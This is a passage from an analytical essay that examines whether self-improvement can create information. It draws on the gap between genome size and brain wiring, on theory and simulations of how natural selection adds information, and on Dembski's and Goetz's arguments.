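Zhang and colleagues try to show that this design is sufficient with a theorem that such a program can reach any source code through a series of working programs. The theorem does not follow from their definitions. The code e already includes M, V and the time limit, so every program has exactly one successor. If M leaves the code unchanged, for example, the program never reaches any other code. The proof replaces M with a procedure that counts through all possible texts, and finally with one that prints the desired code. Whoever chooses that code supplies the missing information. Even if the theorem held, it would not show that the program improves, because the code it reaches could be good or bad.

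They also argue that the design is necessary. A system that can write anything into any region of its code, they reason, can also make an edit that changes nothing. It must then be able to print its entire code, so it must contain a description of itself. But a program that edits its memory in place can leave the rest unchanged without reading it. Self-improvement also doesn't require the ability to make every possible edit. A system that could rewrite only its learning procedure might keep getting better at improving.

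The proof assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, but a research group can easily provide it by letting a model access the files that contain its program and parameters. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system still depends on outside support. That is true of the model alone, but if the self-improving system consists of the models, computers and people together, the files are already part of it.

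Zhang and colleagues depart furthest from von Neumann on random change. They assign blind mutation to his degenerative regime, below the critical size. In his lecture, however, machines *above* the critical size gain new devices through random changes and can pass them on. Zhang and colleagues themselves write elsewhere in the paper that mutation and inheritance can produce more sophisticated machines. To pass von Neumann's threshold, a machine must be able to build and copy what its tape describes, but it does not have to foresee which changes will turn out well.

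No general procedure can predict whether a program will reach a certain standard of performance. Zhang and colleagues derive this from Rice's theorem, according to which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A self-improving machine can instead run each candidate program for a limited time and keep those that score well, though it will sometimes reject a program that would have done better with more time, or keep one that fails later.

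## How a small genome gives rise to a brain

Von Neumann's machine needs a tape that describes every part of its body. Animals seem to need a much smaller description. A person grows from a fertilised egg with about a gigabyte of DNA, but the wiring of the resulting brain would take hundreds of terabytes to write down. Premise 1 of the information objection is that no process outputs more information than its program and inputs contain. This looks false if a small specification can produce a much larger working system.

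### The size of the gap

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. (A person inherits two copies, one from each parent, but they are almost identical, so the second adds little.)

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates the length of a list of all the brain's connections. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, for a total of about 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying the neuron a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so the full list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. With the widely used count of 86 billion neurons, each synapse takes about 36 bits and the list takes 450 terabytes. This is about 580,000 times the size of the genome, less than the factor of a million that Zador gives.

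The number of synapses is approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. *Lost in translation* cites a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, which gives a total of 12.5 terabytes, still 16,000 times the size of the genome.

The worm *C. elegans* has no such gap. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections needs only about 58,000 bits. Its genome, at about 100 million base pairs, could hold that list more than 3,000 times over, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's. Length is also a poor guide to what a genome can build, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours.

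### Kurzweil and Myers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the brain's design is simpler than it looks, because the genome is far smaller than the data needed to describe the brain's connections. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimates that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information, ignoring repetition, and that the data on the connections are a million times larger. He explains the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes that start from random wiring and then organise it. By 2010 he put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and said half of that was for the brain, which he equated with a million lines of code. His argument doesn't depend on either estimate, because even the full 775-megabyte genome is tiny compared with the data on the connections.

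In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the premise that the brain's design is in the genome. He argued that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools, plus some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain then develops through the interactions of a few hundred billion cells, each with its own history. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Biologists still had to do experiments with other proteins to find out what it does.

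Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both he and Myers think this can't be done. But they disagreed about whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) argues that it doesn't, because later interactions keep adding information to what the genome provides. He compares Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software written for it must be simple.

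The theorem that limits the complexity of a program's output also applies here. For a list of all the connections in an adult brain, it gives

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and womb) + K(chance events) + K(experience) + c

where c covers the laws of physics and the instructions for simulating growth. Myers is right that the genome is only one of these terms. His processor is a good comparison for what people learn during their lives, since software also comes from outside. It is a poor one for innate skills, because nobody installs web-building in a spider. Zador also describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mother who raised them.

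The egg matters too, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, but the egg may add little information of its own. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins, and the parents' genomes directed the chemical packaging of the DNA in egg and sperm. Much of the information in the egg is therefore already in the DNA. Physics and chemistry also drive much of development, including how proteins fold and tissues take shape, and the genome doesn't need to encode their laws. But those laws are the same for all species, so they can't explain why cats and dogs develop differently.

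Mitchell and Cheney agree with Myers that the genome is not a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, and a blueprint usually doesn't include building instructions. They also think "program" suggests a list of explicit instructions carried out in order, which nobody has found in DNA. A recipe is a closer comparison because it doesn't need to include the chemistry of baking, but they find the comparison too vague to base a theory on.

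They propose instead that the genome is a generative model, like the one in a variational autoencoder. This type of neural network has an encoder that compresses pictures of horses, for example, into short codes, and a decoder that turns such codes into new pictures of horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the code and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. A single number in the code rarely corresponds to one feature of the picture, and likewise most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes.

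The analogy also shows why Myers's objection matters. In an artificial autoencoder, the decoder usually has far more parameters than the code has numbers, so counting only the code would badly underestimate what it takes to produce a picture. Counting only DNA would be the same mistake if cells were decoders that came from somewhere else, but an embryo builds its own decoders as it grows. Genes direct the making of new types of cell, and each new type reads the genome differently. The DNA is therefore much closer to being the whole specification than an autoencoder's code is. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how much the physics of cells contributes by itself.

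Kurzweil is roughly right about the part of a newborn's brain design that all healthy people share. Its shortest description probably isn't much longer than the genome. Myers is right that we can infer little from this about a particular adult's brain. He is also right that a short description doesn't make the brain easy to understand, because working out what the description produces can take an immense amount of computation.

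### Rules, chance and experience

Neuroscientists have drawn different conclusions from the gap between the genome's small size and the brain's complexity. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on complexity and infers that the brain must be far simpler than its raw wiring data suggest, so a complete map would be hugely redundant. *Lost in translation* infers that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, because the genome is too small to specify it.

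A short genome could in principle produce the same enormous wiring diagram in every person, just as a short program prints the same digits of pi on every computer. But if chance also affects the wiring, a complete map may contain terabytes of information that can't be compressed. The sizes of the genome and the map don't show which is closer to the truth, so we have to look at how brains develop.

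The fruit fly's eye shows how one set of repeated rules can wire thousands of neurons. The eye has about 800 small units, each of which sends a bundle of nerve fibres to the brain. Six fibres in each bundle, each of a different type, spread out to six different targets, and each target receives six fibres from six different bundles. Listing a target for each of these roughly 4,800 neurons would take about 46,000 bits, but the fly needs only one set of rules for the six types, applied in every bundle.

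Ji, Wu and Altschuler (2021), in *Analysis of growth cone extension in standardized coordinates*, investigated one of these rules. Two of the types, R3 and R4, set off at mirror-image angles, but R3 grows faster and ends up at a more distant target. The researchers genetically changed the identity of some cells so that a bundle had two R3s or two R4s. The two matching cells grew at about the same speed, so cell type sets the speed. The wiring changed in 48 of 49 bundles with two R4s, but in only 15 of 36 with two R3s. It is less clear what sets the direction. The fibres may repel their neighbours, but a model in which they all repel each other equally didn't fit the measurements.

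Rules could also guide wiring over longer distances. *C. elegans* could store its wiring as a list, but a table of a mouse's connections would take about 10 terabytes, according to *Constructive connectomics*. The paper proposes that the cells' family tree guides the wiring instead. As cells divide, related cells end up near each other with similar patterns of gene activity, and these patterns form gradients that growing fibres can follow.

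Chance accounts for some of the differences between individuals. *What makes each of us unique?* describes work by Linneweber and colleagues on a group of neurons in the fly's visual system. The number of these neurons varied from 22 to 68, and which of two areas each one targets is partly random. Flies whose neurons differed more between the left and right sides were better at walking towards an object. The trait was stable over a fly's life and varied even among genetically identical flies, but their offspring did not inherit it. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* found that small differences at synapses in the fly's olfactory system correlated with which of two unpleasant odours a fly preferred.

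However, most of the wiring in a fly's brain is not random. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* found that the large, strong connections in one fly mostly matched those in another. The exception was the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. Its main neurons varied a lot, and some of its wiring looked almost random.

Nobody knows how much information chance adds to a human brain, but it could be a great deal. If each synapse connected at random to one of 1,000 neurons within reach, recording the connections would take about 10 bits per synapse, or 125 terabytes for the whole brain. None of this information would have to be in the genome. It would also contain nothing about how to build a good brain, just as Ashby's random moves contained nothing about how to play chess.

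Experience supplies information about the animal's own surroundings. Rats map their surroundings with place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. According to Zador, rat pups form such a map the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, so the ability is innate. The maps themselves come from experience, because new ones form whenever a rat enters a new environment. Face recognition is similar. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn to recognise individuals.

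Experience probably accounts for only a small part of the 450 terabytes. For experience to supply all of it in 20 years, the brain would have to store almost 6 million bits every second.

### A small network that writes a larger one

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain a "genomic bottleneck". He suggests the bottleneck may be useful, because a genome too small to list the brain's connections has to encode general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

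In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether compact rules can produce a network that performs well before it has learned anything. They used a small neural network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. For recognising handwritten digits, each neuron in the large network had a ten-bit label. The small network took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every connected pair generated the weights of the large network.

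The two networks learned in turns:

1. The large network trained briefly on the task.
2. The small network learned to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it could.
3. The small network generated a fresh set of weights, and the large network started again from these.

After 500 rounds on the digits, a network with 1,973 parameters could generate one with 636,010. The table shows how well the generated networks did before any further training. Random guessing gets 10 per cent on both image tasks.

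| Task | Compression | Generated network, untrained | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

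When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to chance. The small network had therefore captured how the connections were arranged, not just their typical strength.

The evidence that compression extracts general rules is mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. On the photographs, the generated network started from a better score but then learned no faster than usual. But when the researchers moved from photographs to house numbers, the generated weights were as useful as the full trained weights, although the small network that generated them had 92 times fewer parameters. In the cheetah task, ordinary networks often made the cheetah move in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back, whereas the generated ones made it run normally. The generated networks also adapted faster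 when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent.

This is consistent with the theorem. At 32 bits per parameter, the small network for the digits takes up about 8 kilobytes and the large one 2.5 megabytes. The large network can be regenerated from the small one and the labelling scheme, so the large network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 8 kilobytes plus the length of a short program. Evidently, most of the 2.5 megabytes in an ordinary network isn't needed to recognise digits fairly well.

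The experiments are still far from the brain's ratio of about 580,000 to 1. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because it only needs longer labels to tell more neurons apart. But this doesn't show that such a small network could make a brain-sized one do anything useful. They also used the trained weights to correct the "genome" directly, whereas an animal can't write what it has learned into its DNA.

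### Whether growth has to run its course

The small network works out each connection in one step, without simulating any growth. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger thinks a brain can't come about this way. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) reports his view that the genome is an algorithm that has to be run from start to finish to get its result. At each step, some genes become active, and their products change which genes can do so next. Some steps are possible only once, at a particular stage of growth.

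Hiesinger says that a gigabyte of genome can "produce much much more information through a growth process". He compares growth to Rule 110, a cellular automaton like those Finzi and colleagues trained networks on. Its rule fits into 8 bits, yet it can carry out any computation a computer can if given the right starting row. If information means Kolmogorov complexity, his claim is wrong, because even a billion steps from a simple starting row add only about 40 bits. But growth can add a lot of logical depth, which is probably closer to what he means.

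His claim that there are no short cuts is harder to assess. No general method can predict everything that a system like Rule 110 will do, but particular cases may still have short cuts, like the one Finzi and colleagues' networks found for Rule 54. Nobody has shown that brain growth has no short cuts.

Hiesinger goes further and argues that growth is the only known route to human intelligence. He told TechTalks in 2021 that nobody had yet shown a grown artificial network doing something that ordinary deep learning can't. Since then, AI systems have become far more capable using networks whose layout is fixed before training, which suggests that intelligence in general doesn't require growth. Hiesinger's claim was about human intelligence specifically, so this doesn't directly refute it.

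### What follows for premise 1

Development shows that a small specification can yield a large working system. This is consistent with the theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, because anything in the brain that did not come from the genome came from the egg, chance, experience or the laws of physics.

If information means functional information, development probably does refute premise 1. Nobody can calculate the functional information of a brain's wiring, but the genome's 6.2 billion bits are fewer than two for every million bits in the wiring list. If a working brain needs even two bits in a million to be right, it has more functional information than the genome could store as a list. It seems likely to need at least that many, given the connections newborn animals need to walk, hunt or build webs.

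Even so, an animal's growth is not self-improvement. A kitten's brain is no better designed than its mother's, because growth carries out a design without revising it. Brains improved over the generations only because genomes changed and natural selection kept some of the changes.

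## How natural selection adds information to genomes

The design information in a genome comes from differences in survival and reproduction, which depend on the environment. Mutations can't supply it because they are random.

Suppose that half the hares on an island are white and half are brown. If the island is snowy, foxes catch all the brown hares before they breed, and if it is bare, they catch all the white ones. A visitor can then tell whether the island is snowy from the colour of any hare in the next generation, which was not possible with the first. If both kinds of island are equally common, that colour provides one bit of Shannon information about the island. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes a measure based on correlations of this kind between organisms and their environment.

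Foxes are rarely so thorough. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and leaves wᵢ offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

qᵢ = pᵢ wᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring in the whole population. The blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* points out that this is Bayes's theorem, with the old shares as the prior and relative success in breeding as the evidence.

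If white hares leave twice as many offspring as brown ones, their share rises from a half to two thirds, then to four fifths, and reaches 99.9 per cent after ten generations. To measure the change in bits, one can use

D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ)

with the starting shares as pᵢ and the current ones as qᵢ. The hares have gained 0.08 bits after one generation, 0.28 after two and 0.99 after ten.

More deaths allow more selection. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky describes a species in which two parents have 16 children, of whom only two breed. This halves the possibilities three times, which gives 3 bits of information. In practice selection will produce less, because many of the deaths are due to chance.

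### Forty steps, one at a time

Selection achieves far more when it can act on parts of a design separately. For example, if only one combination of settings works for a row of 40 on-off switches, and each trial tests only whether the whole row works, a blind search takes about 1.1 trillion trials on average. Each failed trial rules out just one combination in about a trillion.

Now suppose a test shows whether a change has brought the row closer to the right setting. A search starts with 20 switches wrong, flips one at random each time, and keeps the change only if it helps. At first, about half the flips help. When only one switch is still wrong, one flip in 40 does. The search takes about 144 flips on average. Any method that gets one yes or no per trial needs about 40 trials to find an unknown setting, so blind variation with a good test comes fairly close to the best possible.

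In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) works through the example of a fish that evolves a new organ, such as a detector for electric fields. The organ takes 40 bits of design information and increases the number of offspring by 20 per cent. Only about one fish in a trillion would have the whole organ by chance. But if the organ can evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each increasing the number of offspring by 2 per cent, one fish in 16 already has the first stage by chance. That stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so all ten take about 1,300. The fish gain 0.03 bits per generation, not counting any time spent waiting for a useful variant to appear.

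The calculation only works if the stages exist. If an organ were useless until all 40 bits were right, selection would have nothing to act on before then, and the organ could arise only by blind search.

### How fast a species can gain information

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how fast natural selection adds information to genomes. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, which is close to functional information. He found that the rate of gain is proportional to the reproductive loss a population suffers while a better version of a gene replaces another.

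*Selection As Noisy Channel* derives this price, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out in 1957. Let p be the share of the population that has the better version, and let s be its advantage, say 0.01 for 1 per cent more offspring. While some individuals lack it, the population breeds less well than it could, by about s(1 − p) in each generation. Meanwhile p grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation. Dividing one by the other gives a price of 1/p for each unit of growth in p, so the total price of going from a starting share p₀ to the whole population is

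∫ dp/p = −ln p₀

The total substitution load does not depend on the gene's advantage s, because a strongly favoured gene imposes a larger load per generation but takes fewer generations to spread. For a gene with initial frequency p₀, the total load is −ln p₀ and the information gained is −log₂ p₀ bits, so selection adds 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits per unit of load.

Kimura estimated the substitution load, the fitness a population loses while selection replaces old gene variants with new ones, at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to a gain of 0.29 bits of genetic information. He estimated that at this rate the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. That is 12.5 megabytes, about a sixtieth of what the human genome could hold.

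Worden had derived a similar limit in 1995, measuring information in the traits of a whole species instead of in its DNA. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than one with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members, and halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. If each pair has N offspring, Worden's long-run limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for all traits together, whether or not the species reproduces sexually.

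In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a much higher figure for sexual species. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and then loses its less fit half. The population can gain up to about 1 bit per generation through mutation alone, and around √G bits with recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents.

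This happens because the better half of a varied population can be better at many places in the genome at once. If G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random, they have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half averages about 40 more good bits than the whole population. Recombination then shuffles these genomes, so their children vary about as much as the original population did, and the next cull can gain about as many good bits. Without recombination, copies of the few best genomes soon take over, and further progress has to wait for new mutations. The post summary *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* applies the same reasoning to harmful mutations. If a sexual species carries N of them on average, removing the worse half lowers the average by around √N.

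For a human genome with 100 million relevant bits, MacKay's formula allows selection to add up to 10,000 bits per generation. Worden calls this absurd. He argues that proteins don't fold a little better with every correct letter of DNA, and that a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does, so the contributions to fitness don't simply add up. He also can't see how sex could make a new trait spread faster once it exists.

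Worden adds up the time for ten stages because each has to wait for the one before. But if the stages are useful independently, recombination lets them spread at the same time and end up in the same fish, and the whole organ takes about 130 generations. His other argument is right about a new protein fold or any organ that is useless when incomplete, but it is weaker for traits like height, which depend on thousands of genes with small effects.

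### Why the old limits were too strict

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They compare how likely each outcome of evolution is with selection and without it, using the same formula for D as above. If selection fixes n letters of DNA and leaves the rest to chance, it has added 2n bits. Their bound on the gain in one generation is

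ΔD ≤ kNC

Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally the individuals breed. If only the better half breeds, C = 1, so a population of 1,000 could in principle gain 1,000 bits in one generation, or 2,000 if selection acts on both parents.

Removing half of a population can provide much more than one bit of information. There are about 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to choose 500 animals out of 1,000, so the choice can contain up to 995 bits. Nearly all of this capacity went unused with the hares, because the same bit about snow determined whether each animal survived. A population whose members differ in thousands of ways can use more of it.

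Hledík and colleagues find that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each part of the genome. A useful mutation that first appears in one member of an asexual population of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of taking over by luck alone. Selection can make this certain by letting only that individual breed, which gains 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection only improves the odds, but in a population of size N it can gain up to N bits per unit, because less of the cost comes from speeding up a spread that might have happened anyway. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models, so in effect they studied only the less efficient case.

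In one simulation, each of 40 organisms had 1,000 places in its genome where a better version of a gene increased fitness by 1 per cent, and these effects multiplied instead of adding up. Selection made so little difference at any one place that the place held only about 0.09 bits of information, but the whole genome held 88 bits. Maintaining them required only 0.0012 bits per generation. Multiplying fitness effects alone therefore doesn't invalidate a model like MacKay's.

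Mutation keeps destroying the information that selection adds, so selection must also maintain it. When selection on each gene is strong, the amount of information a genome can maintain depends mainly on the mutation rate. Weak selection on each gene can maintain far more information with the same total amount of selection, especially with recombination.

The new bound would allow 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, to accumulate in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was strong and changing conditions would have undone part of the gain. Nobody knows the true rate, but no law of nature fixes it at one bit per generation. Sex evolved, so evolution has produced at least one change that can greatly improve its ability to make further improvements.

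### Evolution inside a computer

In 2000, the biologist Thomas Schneider tested whether selection could produce a measurable amount of information from nothing. His program, ev, imitated the way proteins find their binding sites on DNA. Each of 64 digital organisms had a genome of 256 letters. One part encoded a recogniser, which played the protein's role, and Schneider designated 16 positions elsewhere as binding sites. In every generation, each organism received one random mutation. The program counted how many sites each recogniser missed and how often it bound in the wrong place, then replaced the worse half of the population with copies of the better half.

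A recogniser needs log₂(256/16), or 4 bits per site, to pick out 16 positions among 256. Schneider calculated the information the sites actually held from how similar their letters were. A position that has the same letter in every site holds 2 bits, while one where all four letters are equally common holds none. The information started near zero and rose to about 4 bits per site, and the first organism without errors appeared after 704 generations. By then the 16 sites together had gained about 64 bits, or 0.09 per generation. The information decayed when Schneider switched selection off.

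Ev's recogniser either binds to a site or doesn't, while real proteins bind to different sites with different strengths. *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* calls the on-off model a strong assumption. This simplification weakens ev as a model of real binding sites, but it doesn't change where the 64 bits came from.

Also in 2000, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier studied information across entire genomes in Avida, the world of self-copying programs, using a population of 3,600 with genomes fixed at 100 instructions. The less the instruction at a position varied among the surviving programs, the more that position probably mattered. Adding this up over the genome gave an estimate of how much information it held about its environment, and the estimate rose as the programs evolved. According to *Complexity, Natural Selection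 and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, they compared selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a door. Selection similarly lets useful mutations through and keeps most of the others out.

*Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) used more digital organisms to test whether information had risen only because it accompanied something else that selection favoured. It compared information with genome length and a neutral marker. Selection on information was strong, because every trait that helps an organism has to be encoded in its genome, and information had to increase in a fixed environment.

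In the best-known Avida experiment, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*) tested whether selection could produce a complex function. They started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on numbers received extra computing time, which let them reproduce faster. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. It requires at least five NAND instructions, the only logical instruction available, which outputs a 0 when both bits are 1 and a 1 otherwise. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

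EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it, although they produced more than a billion different programs in total. Those populations effectively had to find the right setting of all 40 switches at once.

The researchers traced one successful line of descent through 111 steps. Of the mutations, 45 were helpful, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. One harmful mutation came just before EQU appeared and was necessary for it. The programs that first performed EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier ones. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* also reports that no particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding some of the simpler functions, programs still evolved EQU by other routes.

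If a formula generates Avida's random numbers, the final programs have low Kolmogorov complexity, like AlphaZero's trained network. But their functional information for performing EQU has still increased.

### Whether the information was there all along

William Dembski is a mathematician who advocates intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. He and the engineer Robert Marks have argued that experiments like these only move existing information around. They say a search succeeds because someone has built knowledge of the target into the fitness function, the rule that scores the candidates.

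They measure this knowledge as "active information". If a blind search finds the target with probability p, and an assisted search finds it with probability q, the active information is

I₊ = log₂(q/p)

For the 40 switches, one random trial succeeds with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so a search that is certain to succeed has 40 bits of active information. (If one gives the blind search 144 trials as well, the figure falls to about 33.)

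Dembski and Marks then ask how hard it is to find a good search. Suppose the average success rate over all possible searches is p, no better than blind chance. Then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. The probability of choosing such a search at random is therefore at most p/q. In bits, that is an improbability of at least −log₂(p/q), which equals the active information. They conclude that the information has moved from the target to the choice of search rather than appearing from nowhere, and they call this conservation of information.

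The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that all search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions. Suppose there are four designs, each of which scores either 0 or 1, and all 16 ways of assigning the scores are equally likely. If the first design scores 1, eight assignments are still possible, and the second design scores 1 in four of them. Testing one design gives no information about the others, so it makes no difference which one is tried next. William Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch* used these theorems to argue that Darwinian evolution is no better than blind search unless somebody has chosen the fitness function to suit it.

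The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2007 that the average over all fitness functions has little to do with the real world. If every function were equally likely, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as disastrous as replacing the entire genome with random letters. Yet nearly all children are fine, despite being born with dozens of new mutations. Similar genomes usually build similar bodies, so how well one genome does is good evidence of how well similar ones will do. Häggström added that treating all the possibilities as equally likely is an assumption about the world, which needs evidence like any other. The same objection applies to the argument about choosing a search at random.

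Simple physical laws make the assumption especially implausible. Forty switches have about a trillion settings, so even a list that only marks each setting as good or bad takes about a trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. Almost all such lists have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. A world with short laws and a fairly simple starting state will seldom produce a list without such a pattern.

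Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit criticised Dembski's earlier measure, "complex specified information". They showed that he sometimes calculated the probability of an object as if its parts had come together by pure chance, and sometimes from what was known about its history. An eye is extremely improbable by the first method, but that method doesn't measure how likely an eye is to evolve through a series of useful stages.

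Wolpert himself rejected Dembski's use of the theorems in a review titled "William Dembski's treatment of the No Free Lunch theorems is written in jello". One of his objections was that the theorems concern searches of a fixed fitness function. Living things evolve together, so faster foxes change which traits help a hare survive, and Wolpert noted that the theorems don't generally hold for such coevolution.

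Dembski and Marks are right that the information has a source. In 2010 they and two colleagues, George Montañez and Winston Ewert, traced ev's success to two features that Schneider had supplied. The program counts errors, which shows whether an organism is getting closer to a solution, and the recogniser's structure suits the task. They also found that a simple method that improves one candidate step by step used these features more efficiently than ev. These findings are consistent with Schneider's claim that selection can transfer information from an environment to a genome.

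Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them. That limit is not very restrictive when the environment includes an ecosystem of other evolving species.

But a source of information does not have to contain the finished design, and Ashby's tester did not. Lenski and colleagues specified what EQU should output, but not the sequence of instructions that would produce that output. A list of the correct outputs for all nine operations takes only 36 bits.

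No one has to put the information there on purpose, either. *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 feature on Avida, describes how Adami's team left early versions running overnight and found in the morning that evolution had taken a strange path because of a programming error. The programs had adapted to their world as it was, including features its designers didn't know about.

So natural selection is consistent with premise 1 of the information objection if information means Shannon information about the environment. It violates premise 2, because every generation's births and deaths bring in new data. Life's initial specification was a small genome, or something simpler, and it didn't limit what later genomes could contain.

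### Did evolution slow down while intelligence rose?

Premise 3 is that greater capability requires more information, but it doesn't specify how much more. Phil Goetz's essay *Information theory and FOOM* uses evolution to argue that a small amount of added information may produce a large gain in capability. ("FOOM" is a nickname for an intelligence explosion.) Proteins consist of modules called domains, and Goetz takes these to hold almost all the information in a genome. By his figures, 84 per cent of the domains found in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, are more than 2 billion years old. Nearly everything we would call intelligence has evolved since then. He argues that evolution therefore came to add information more slowly, while the intelligence it produced rose faster and faster. With 51 per cent of the information in human DNA, one could build a bacterium at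 best, and with 95 to 99 per cent, a chimpanzee.

His evidence is weaker than these figures make it seem. He calculated the 84 per cent from a 2009 survey by the biologist Michael Levitt, which counted the families of domains that different groups of organisms share today. Groups can share a family that arose after they split, because genes also pass between species, especially through viruses. Researchers are also more likely to have discovered the families that many species share, which makes the shared fraction look too large. Commenters on the essay raised both problems, but none could say how large the errors were.

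The difference between early and later rates also depends on when life began. Goetz told a commenter that 73 per cent of bacterial domains had evolved in the first billion years of life and the rest in the next two billion, which makes the early rate more than five times the later one. Another commenter objected that life began 3.7 billion years ago, which would extend the early period to 1.7 billion years and reduce the ratio to about three. Goetz accepted that this could make the curve straighter.

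More fundamentally, counting domains leaves out much of the design. One commenter compared a genome to a computer program, which stops working if its pieces are rearranged, even though it has about as many bits as before. Goetz answered that the amount of DNA that controls when genes are active is only a small fraction of the amount that codes for proteins. This is wrong for humans. Protein-coding sequences make up between 1 and 2 per cent of the human genome, while one estimate cited by Hledík and colleagues is that selection constrains 8.2 per cent. Most of the DNA that selection preserves therefore lies outside the coding sequences, and Goetz's figures miss whatever evolution added there after new domains had largely stopped appearing.

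He also suggests that information grew with the logarithm of time while intelligence grew exponentially. As he admits, no measurements support either curve. There is also no scale for comparing a bacterium's intelligence with a chimpanzee's.

A more modest version of Worden's claim is easier to defend. He assumes that animal brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, or 10 million bits in total. The human brain grew rapidly over about 2 million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years. At the same rate, those generations would have added 10,000 bits, a thousandth of the total. Worden infers that the human brain is mostly a larger version of a primate brain, with more circuits of the old kinds and few new ones. Hledík and colleagues showed that his rate isn't a firm limit, but even at ten times that rate, the human additions would be only 1 per cent of 10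 million bits.

These additions had such large effects partly because most of what people know doesn't come from their genomes. A child, for example, learns a language of tens of thousands of words within a few years, none of which are in its DNA. Krakauer notes that learning lets organisms overcome the limit on how fast selection can transfer information into DNA. Goetz likewise suspected that intelligence had increased because more complex animals can take in more from their surroundings.

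## AI systems that learn from their own output

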